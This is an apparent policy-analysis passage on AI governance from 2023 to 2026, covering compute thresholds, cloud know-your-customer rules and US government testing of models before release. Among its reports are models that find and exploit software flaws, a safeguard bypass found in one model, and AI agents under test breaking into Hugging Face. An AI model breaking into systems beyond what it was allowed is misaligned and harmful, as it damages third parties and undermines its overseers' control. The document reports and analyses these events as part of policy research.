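OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most advanced AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Creating such a body would be a large decision for states, because the nuclear agency has its own treaty and states had to agree to let its inspectors in. No existing international body had the authority to inspect an AI company, and neither the United States nor China offered to create one that did.

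A United Nations advisory body considered an AI agency in its final report of September 2024 but did not recommend one at that stage. It favoured a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments and a small office in the UN secretariat. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue the next year. The UN could add both to its existing work because it already organises expert reports and meetings. Inspection by an agency, however, would have required governments to give up some control over their own companies.

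### The cloud rule that had a host

Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies are the hardest case for the host explanation. On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Companies would also have had to report certain large AI training runs by those customers. The bureau pointed out in its announcement that other industries have similar requirements. Banks are a familiar example.

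The proposal seemed to have the institutional and political support it needed. A new office inside BIS was responsible for it, according to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024). It was based on both Trump's January 2021 cybersecurity order and Biden's AI order (Blank Rome, 2024), so it had some support from both administrations.

Even so, a database copy of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, collected in March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised. There is no sign of a final version or a formal withdrawal since then.

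Trump's revocation of Biden's order weakened the legal basis for reports on AI training, but it did not remove the basis for identity checks, because the 2021 order remained. The national emergency behind that order continues until April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). BIS seems to have left the rule unfinished more for lack of will than for lack of authority.

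Industry opposition is one possible reason. Microsoft had promoted the idea in 2023, but *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that in April 2024 the company asked the Commerce Department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the proposal. Microsoft wanted a narrower rule, not the absence of one. Even without industry opposition, a new administration with other priorities could easily have let the proposal lapse.

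Parts of the idea then returned through export controls. A January 2025 BIS rule introduced a know-your-customer form for companies that manufacture and package chips, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). That May, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company could require a licence if the supplier knew that Chinese customers would use them to train AI models for certain military or intelligence purposes (Morrison Foerster, *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*). The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring overseas data centres to investigate who their customers are and who owns or controls those customers.

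A lenient coder could count the November rule as adoption. The idea is still classified as "not taken up" here because the new duty applies to restricted chips abroad and is meant to find customers linked to particular countries. American cloud companies still have no general duty to identify customers who rent enough computing power in the United States to train a frontier model. If the rule did count, know-your-customer checks would be a late success with a host, which would somewhat strengthen the host explanation.

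### Whether a host causes adoption

The table compares the ideas discussed above and adds developer liability, for which courts already existed.

| Idea | Existing body | What was missing | Outcome, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | BIS | Little | Binding rule |
| Government AI safety institutes | British science department; NIST | Power to compel tests | Voluntary practice |
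| Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers | BIS | A decision to finish the rule | Not taken up |
| Developer liability | Courts and attorneys general | A special statute | Not taken up |
| Licensing of frontier developers | None with the authority | A statute and a regulator | Not taken up |
| A new international agency | None with the authority | A treaty and an inspectorate | Not taken up |

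Two of the four ideas with a host institution succeeded, and neither of the two without one did. This is consistent with a host helping but not being enough. BIS's record supports the same conclusion. With much the same legal authority each time, the bureau produced rules that lasted, rules it never enforced and a proposal it never finished.

BIS and its powers existed before anyone proposed controls on AI chips, so the idea's later success can't explain why the host existed. With the institutes, political support for the idea partly created the host. Sunak and Biden wanted something to announce, and officials found or built places to put it. The EU did this on a larger scale in 2024, when the Commission created its AI Office inside an existing department to help enforce the AI Act. A government determined to adopt an idea can usually create a host, so a missing host may only show that nobody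 powerful wanted the idea enough.

The effect of lacking an existing institution is hard to separate from the effect of cost to incumbents, since licensing and an international agency would have both needed new institutions and restricted the leading developers. Export controls are the most useful exception. BIS adopted them despite the cost to Nvidia, which took a charge of about $4.5 billion in 2025 after new restrictions on one of its chips. A strong existing institution and a national security argument apparently outweighed the cost to a very large company, at least until the policy loosened.

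If the definition of a host includes willingness to act, then a body that fails to act was never a host, and no case can disprove the explanation. The know-your-customer proposal might then no longer count as a counterexample. A fair test would judge willingness before the outcome is known, using evidence such as staff assignments, budget requests or the answers that NIST employees gave to the advocates.

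### How hosts change ideas

Politics explains the institutes' new names better than their hosts do, even though "safety" became "standards" in an agency that writes standards. NIST was the host under both Biden and Trump, and the name changed only after the change of president. Britain's institute also stayed in the same department when it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The hosts do explain why both institutes tested models by agreement and never became regulators.

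Know-your-customer checks are a clearer example. Microsoft's idea was to know who uses powerful AI infrastructure, and a dangerous customer could be of any nationality. But the 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, because its legal basis was an emergency over foreign cyberattacks. By November 2026, the main question for a data centre was whether a customer had links to China or another embargoed country. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which BIS doesn't regard as the same kind of security threat. It also wouldn't cover an American developer that trained a dangerous model in Texas.

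## Whether compliance can be measured

An institution that enforces a rule needs a way to find out who has broken it. A speed limit of 50 km/h mostly provides one, because a police officer's radar and a driver's speedometer give roughly the same number, whereas a duty to "drive carefully" leaves much more for a court to decide. If measurability explains why some AI governance ideas succeed and others fail, proposals should be easier to draft, defend and copy when officials can measure compliance than when someone has to judge it.

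### Coverage, conduct and risk

Officials may need to measure three different things:

- Coverage: which companies or models a rule applies to.
- Conduct: whether a company did what the rule requires, such as reporting an incident on time.
- Risk: whether the danger became smaller as a result.

California's SB 53 covers developers based on their training compute and revenue, and officials can check developers' conduct mostly through documents and deadlines. The law has no measure of risk. Developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and nobody has to show that the safeguards made a catastrophe less likely.

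*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was written by experts who advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047. Its chapter on coverage lists four kinds of threshold, with examples from other fields.

| Basis of the threshold | Possible measure for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue or number of employees | US employers with ten or fewer staff are exempt from some injury records |
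| Cost | Training compute | Some US factories need a permit if they emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact | Number of users | The EU has stricter rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users |

One recommendation is to choose the measure that best matches the rule's purpose, then check whether it is practical. That depends partly on when the measurement becomes available. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but test results come later and user numbers later still. A duty to handle training data carefully is of little use if the developer learns only after release that it applied.

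Outsiders can't always check whether an employer is complying with a law. A New York City law on hiring software let employers decide for themselves whether it covered them. Many published nothing, and outsiders couldn't tell whether those employers were exempt or breaking the law.

### Calculating training compute

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes tokens (words or pieces of words). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula for many of these models:

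C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from each parameter taking about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program corrects the model.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

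A model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵ but reaches only 36% of the American threshold of 10²⁶. The company would have to notify the European Commission and assess the model for systemic risks, but SB 53 would not apply to the model. To reach the American threshold, the company would need to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed in use. With the guidelines' figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, with half that speed in use), 16,000 chips would take about 53 days to train the model in the example. A cloud company could make this estimate for a customer without seeing the model.

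The Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check" and liked that compute combines model size and data in one number. Size alone can mislead. One model in the guidelines has 600 million parameters but took more compute than another with 3.8 billion, because its developer used eleven times as much data. The Commission also uses a much lower compute figure, 10²³, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A model above that figure still does not count as general-purpose if it can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

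The formula is simple, but deciding what to count is harder. Developers must include the compute they used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples they discarded. They can leave out the compute used on failed experiments that only taught their staff something. Their estimates may also be off by 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations could have used slightly more than the EU threshold.

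In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider the exact method of measuring compute unimportant, because the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth. The EU's AI Act also counts the compute used for fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because it usually adds only about 1% and many companies may fine-tune the same model.

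### From research papers to statutes

Compute thresholds moved quickly from research to law. According to Heim and Koessler, only a few papers had suggested them, including "Frontier AI Regulation" in July 2023. Biden's executive order used one less than four months later. EU negotiators agreed on another in December 2023, at the end of a 36-hour session described in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Heim and Koessler published their defence of the idea in May 2024.

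| Date | Measure | Operations | Additional tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None for general models | Revoked January 2025 |
| December 2023 | EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission can designate other models | In force |
| 2024 | California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for main duties | In force |
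| 2026 | New York and Illinois laws | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for main duties | Enacted |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million for any duty, $500 million for main duties | Draft |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending for higher levels | Introduced |

No publicly known model had used 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order, so the threshold placed almost no burden on companies at first. This makes it hard to tell whether the threshold succeeded because officials could measure compliance or because the burden was so small.

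The later American texts clearly borrowed from earlier ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the June 2026 draft closely tracks the state laws, including their definition of a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk with nearly the same figures as California's law: about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

### Why critics distrust the number

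*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the computer scientist Sara Hooker called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The main objection is that the level of danger associated with a given number of operations changes over time.

Developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. With a range this wide, legislators can't write a law with a reliable schedule for lowering its compute threshold.

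Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute after training, for example by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the American order, the EU threshold and Britain's emerging approach all ignore this compute. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if a developer compensates with more compute after training.

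*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring compute as a weighted sum of the logarithms of the amounts used during and after training. This would probably track capability better. But a developer can't know before release how much compute its customers will use, so regulators would lose the advantage of having the figure early.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, causes a similar problem. Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the smaller one's total. A company could therefore use 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and 5 × 10²⁴ to train a smaller version of it. The smaller version would stay below the EU threshold but might keep much of the original's ability.

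France and Germany worried about the opposite error. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that they wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts supported revising the threshold and letting companies rebut the presumption of risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission, which can change the threshold without a new law, had not committed to doing so by April 2026, although tens of models were expected to pass it within months.

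Both criticisms can be right, since a threshold can miss small, dangerous models while catching large, ordinary ones. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter to help regulators identify models that need a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues agree that it "should not be used alone". This defence works well if the threshold leads only to a notification and an evaluation, because mistakes then do little harm. It works less well for the American state laws, where compute and revenue trigger the main duties without a closer look at the model.

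### Revenue tests and designation

Legislators have responded mainly by adding a revenue test. Revenue is easy to check from company accounts, and the test spares universities and small start-ups. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. The test misses small companies with powerful models, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that it can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The FRONTIER Act would partly avoid the latter problem by requiring high AI spending as well as revenue for its upper levels.

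The bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary includes no power to lower them, although falling compute requirements are the strongest reason to change the compute threshold. The June draft was more neutral, providing for yearly recommendations, starting in 2028, on whether to update key definitions.

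The EU relies more on official judgement. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using evidence such as test results, the size of the training data or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models, and companies can contest their classification. This makes errors easier to correct, but a company whose model is below the threshold can't be certain whether the stricter duties will apply to it.

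### Measuring capability and risk

Capability thresholds would track danger more closely than compute or revenue thresholds. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the capability thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and tried to turn them into common minimum standards. They found that OpenAI defines cyber risk by what a model can do and Google DeepMind by how much additional harm it would cause, while Anthropic's policy has no formal cyber threshold.

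In April 2026 this led to different treatment of two similar models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six. OpenAI's policy required additional safeguards for GPT-5.5, the weaker model. Anthropic's policy required none on cyber grounds, although the company chose to restrict access to its model. Anterola and colleagues propose that even one complete attack within a fixed computing budget should trigger stronger safeguards at any company.

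This would give regulators a capability test that outsiders can repeat, but it wouldn't measure risk. To measure risk, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success causes. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises by $140 million to $240 million.

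The real inputs are much less certain. The researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculate that a highly capable model available to the public would add about $68 billion. But many of their figures are their own assumptions, and they leave out AI's help to defenders. A regulator could hardly fine a company for exceeding a limit based on such a calculation.

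Biological risk is even harder to measure, because there have been almost no sophisticated modern attacks to check forecasts against. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much its models improved people's laboratory protocols. The improvement ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 could easily be noise.

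Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible numerical minimum for biology, but they propose one for AI that automates AI research: progress at least five times faster than the previous trend for at least three months.

### Ideas without a measure

A general duty of reasonable care, like those in Colorado's AI Act and SB 1047, sets no numerical threshold for compliance. Courts routinely apply this standard to doctors and drivers by drawing on many earlier cases and established professional practice, but they have little of either for frontier AI developers.

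Colorado enacted its law anyway, so a vague duty can pass. The state's later switch to disclosure fits the measurability explanation, but disclosure is also cheaper for companies. SB 53 suggests that cost mattered more than vagueness, because legislators kept some vague terms in clauses that cost companies relatively little. For example, a developer must decide whether a model's deception "materially" increases catastrophic risk.

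It is harder to prove that an AI model is safe than to show that its developer took care. A test can reveal a danger, but passing it doesn't prove that there is none. A company may struggle to apply even a standard it wrote itself. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic wrote of its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes".

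The FRONTIER Act would have private verifiers judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The summary gives no common unit for comparing benefits with risk.

The pause letter's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", was also impossible to apply consistently. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, and the letter left open whether "powerful" meant compute, test scores or something else. Its organisers could have fixed this by choosing a number, as later proposals did. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set compute limits, with thresholds for outright bans ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. No government has adopted any of these limits, so precise numbers did not overcome the objections to halting development.

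### How well measurability predicts adoption

The table asks whether an official could check compliance with each of the twelve ideas without judging how safe a model is.

| Idea | What an official would check | Measurable? | Outcome, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | A published document | Yes | Binding rule |
| Compute thresholds | Number of operations | Yes | Binding rule |
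| Chip export controls | Chip performance and destination | Yes | Binding rule |
| Third-party audits | Whether an auditor had access | Yes | Binding rule, from 2028 |
| Government testing before release | Whether the government had access | Yes | Voluntary practice |
| Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers | Identity records | Yes | Not taken up |
| Incident reporting with whistleblower protection | Deadlines, but also what counts as an incident | Partly | Binding rule |
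| Developer liability | Whether the developer took reasonable care | No | Not taken up |
| Licensing | Whether a model is safe enough to permit | No | Not taken up |
| A six-month pause | Whether a model is more powerful than GPT-4 | No | Not taken up |
| Government AI safety institutes | No company duty to check | Not applicable | Voluntary practice |
| A new international agency | Depends on its treaty | Unclear | Not taken up |

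Five of the six measurable ideas succeeded to some degree, and none of the three unmeasurable ones did. This pattern is clearer than the one for voluntary adoption. But the three unmeasurable ideas (liability, licensing and a pause) were also among the most expensive for the leading developers, so the table can't separate the effect of measurability from that of cost. Hindsight may also have influenced the coding, since compliance with a licence could be measured with a checklist and compliance with a pause could be measured against a compute limit.

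How much a rule would cost companies may help determine whether compliance can be measured. California's legislators replaced SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases with SB 53's duty to publish a framework, which is both cheaper to comply with and easier to check. Legislators can often satisfy companies by requiring a document instead of a judgement about safety.

Know-your-customer rules are the clearest counterexample, because the American proposal stalled even though identity records are easy to check. Its failure also weakened compute thresholds, because cloud companies with good records could have checked developers' compute estimates.

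The voluntary federal testing scheme of 2026 is a different kind of exception, because it relies on a classified benchmark that the public can't examine. A measure that only the government can apply may be enough for a voluntary scheme, but it would be a weaker basis for a fine, which a company could challenge in court.

### Adoption, durability and copying

Little evidence suggests that measurability makes a rule last. Biden's compute threshold was as precise as the ones that survived, but Trump could revoke it on his own. The EU's threshold has lasted, but the group of models above it has changed a great deal, and the Commission has hesitated to update the threshold.

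The evidence on copying is stronger. American legislators used the 10²⁶ compute threshold in successive texts, even as they changed penalties, audits and coverage by revenue. But they also copied much of the surrounding wording, so having an existing statute to copy may have mattered more than the number itself. New York and Illinois took California's compute and revenue thresholds but set a shorter deadline for incident reports. Legislators can easily understand a deadline and bargain over it, while few had a reason, or the technical knowledge, to argue for a different compute threshold.

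## Timing: government testing before release, 2023 to 2026

To test whether timing decides if an idea succeeds, it is better to follow one idea through changing circumstances than to compare different ideas, which differ in much more than their timing. Government testing of frontier models before release is a good choice because American officials promoted it in 2023, said little about it in 2025 and returned to it in 2026.

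### Reports and voluntary tests, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 and 2024, Biden's executive order required developers in the United States to report on tests they ran themselves, but not to let officials test their models. Government testing depended on voluntary agreements, like those made at the Bletchley summit. The US AI Safety Institute signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024.

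Trump ended the reporting duty in January 2025, but the testing agreements continued, even though his administration had little sympathy for the arguments behind them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker. The renamed institute kept testing models and had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

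### Mythos Preview and the return of testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems without human guidance. The company considered the model too dangerous to release publicly, so it gave access to about 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of the programme.

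Mythos Preview was an unusual focusing event because nobody had used it in an attack. A company had announced that its own product was dangerous, and officials believed it. The danger was also much more specific than the dangers politicians had debated in 2023. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with minimal human input. Security agencies already dealt with hacking, so they could act without accepting any theory about losing control of AI.

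The government responded quickly. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups in late April. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office also discussed having the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. SecureWorld writes that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, although its list leaves out Meta.

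### The order Trump declined to sign

Late on Tuesday 19 May, the White House shared with companies a draft executive order that would have created a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models. The president was due to sign it in front of technology executives that Thursday. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already flying to Washington.

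Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. An unnamed official blamed Sacks, who had already left his White House post, for phoning the president and derailing the order. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump beforehand, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Tech Policy Press. OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Some of the people quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was postponed simply because several chief executives couldn't attend.

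These accounts are compatible, because a president with doubts would find it easier to cancel a ceremony that important guests were going to miss. Most of the accounts come from anonymous sources, and officials who wanted the order had a reason to blame an outsider.

According to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory. On the other side, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to make testing mandatory, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a group in the administration that wanted the order signed.

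### From 90 days to 30

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. Senior aides had persuaded him that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to two officials cited in *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The table compares the May draft, which Politico published on 22 May and Gizmodo reproduced in full, with the signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

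| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Consultation with the Commerce Department | Director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |
| Test of a model's hacking ability | Classified | Same |
| Who decides which models the system covers | Director of the National Security Agency | Same |
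| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Same |
| Mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | Not authorised | Same |

The other differences are minor changes of wording. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, played influential roles in an order that ruled out mandatory licensing. But the May draft already contained the same sentence on licensing, so that sentence can't be a concession won after the cancelled ceremony.

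The figures of 90 and 30 days come from the draft and final texts. The evidence that some in industry wanted 14 days is weaker, because it comes from a lobbying firm, BGR, whose *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) does not say who asked for this. The figure is plausible, since IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had publicly called for reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks", as Carvao notes in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. If BGR is right, these companies wanted the draft's limit cut by 76 days, and the final text cut it by 60.

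A shorter period also reduces the work for government testers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, or two a month. If the system covered all of them and the government used the full period for each, testers would have had an average of six models under review at once under the May draft, which allowed three months per review. Under the signed order, which allows one month, they would have two.

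The cut helps companies less than it seems to, however. Just Security points out that the 30 days run before release to "other trusted partners", although many news reports described them as a period before public release. The developer and the government together choose these partners, which use the model to strengthen their defences. The order sets no limit on how long partners can have a model before the public does, so a developer that follows the whole process could wait much longer than 30 days to sell its model widely.

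Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry. In his view, Sacks delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document.

### Security agencies and a classified test

The focus of government testing had changed since 2023. The order's benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", not biological weapons or models that evade human control, which had both worried the organisers of the Bletchley summit. An Anthropic or OpenAI model could therefore pass without anyone in this programme checking for those dangers, although the Commerce Department's institute could still test for them under its own agreements.

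The order also put different agencies in charge. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design the system. The NSA, which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST, the parent of the institute that had done the earlier testing, had only a consulting role. Later in June, officials told the institute to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

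There were practical reasons to choose the NSA. Its staff understand hacking and can handle secrets, and a public test of hacking ability could help attackers. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* (Liu, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

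### Whether the arrangement stayed voluntary

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government showed that it could restrict a model without the new system. It used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It considered the flaw minor and said that other models could do the same things.

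The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards before launch. Cooperating with testers did not protect Anthropic from a recall. The government lifted the restrictions about two weeks later.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was due in the same month. At the government's request, OpenAI first released it to a small group of partners, but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July the administration approved a general release.

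Several commentators concluded that the United States now in effect licensed frontier models. They included the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee and two think tanks with different politics: the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so later cooperation was voluntary "in name only".

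The argument is persuasive about OpenAI's incentives, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor, but it is less persuasive about the law. The directive applied to one company for about two weeks under export law, and no general rule requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. On the scale used for the twelve ideas, government testing is therefore still a voluntary practice, and licensing still counts as not taken up. A court challenge or a second recall could show whether the government can require approval.

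### The unpublished framework

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House finished its testing framework a few weeks later. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions the two events together. The incident can't explain why the framework exists or when it appeared, because the order had already set a deadline of 1 August. It may have influenced what the framework contains, but outsiders can't check this.

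Officials confirmed on 3 August that they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. The White House still chose not to publish the framework, and went through it with companies in a private meeting on 4 August. Nvidia, which makes chips and promotes openly available models, took part.

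The secrecy caused problems beyond the companies involved. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* listed basic uncertainties, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. An NSA official had said the agency wanted access to "all" models (Nextgov/FCW, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

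OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages in September. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how customers in one of OpenAI's own programmes got the model before a wider group. The order encourages this pattern, but a cautious company might do the same on its own with a model that is very good at hacking, so the release is weak evidence of whether the framework works.

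### What timing explains

| Period | Main concern of the US government | Federal duty to report | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | A range of severe risks from AI | Yes | Voluntary, with two developers |
| 2025 | Losing the race with China | No | Voluntary, with little publicity |
| 2026 | Hacking by AI models | No | Voluntary, with at least five developers |

Timing explains the return of government testing fairly well. The change between 2025 and 2026 is especially informative because the president and the party controlling Congress stayed the same. Trump still presented regulation as a threat to innovation in the opening lines of the June order. The difference was that officials now knew about a model that could break into important computer systems.

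Timing explains the form of the policy much less well. In all three periods, testing was voluntary and an existing part of government carried it out. More developers took part in 2026, but the order expressly ruled out compulsory approval, even after Mythos Preview and calls from prominent conservatives for mandatory tests. The explanations based on cost and institutional hosts would predict this, because a voluntary review costs companies little compared with a licence, and the government didn't have to create a new agency or ask Congress for new powers.

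Cost can't explain everything either. The May draft was also voluntary and fairly cheap, but Trump refused to sign it. Twelve days later he signed nearly the same text. The policy window was presumably open on both 21 May and 2 June, so the theory of policy windows does little to explain the difference. The shorter review probably helped, but the timing of a few phone calls and a meeting with aides may have mattered just as much. Political scientists can explain why an order on AI security was likely in mid-2026 much more easily than why it came on 2 June.

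### The order without Mythos, or without preparation

The order probably would not have come in June without Mythos Preview. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the draft to worries about models like it, and the White House began meeting on the subject within weeks of the announcement. Nothing the administration did in 2025 suggests it was planning a similar order.

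A similar order might still have come later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar but weaker hacking abilities that spring, so another model would probably have caused the same alarm before long. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, suggests that the November midterm elections may also have made the administration take AI risks more seriously. The elections may have helped, but winning votes was probably not the president's main aim, because he signed the order in private and kept the framework secret.

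It is harder to say what Mythos Preview would have led to if nobody had prepared a testing policy. Kevin Frazier and the former White House adviser Dean Ball had already proposed a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of new models. The Commerce Department's institute also had staff and agreements in place and had done dozens of assessments. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the May draft as largely an extension of this work, with more coordination between agencies.

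Without that preparation, officials would probably have relied more on improvised measures, such as the block on Project Glasswing and the export directive against Anthropic. They might still have asked the NSA to test models, because it had relevant expertise and the final order gave it the leading role. The institute was therefore helpful but perhaps not essential. Its most important contribution may have been that several companies were already used to giving the government their unreleased models.

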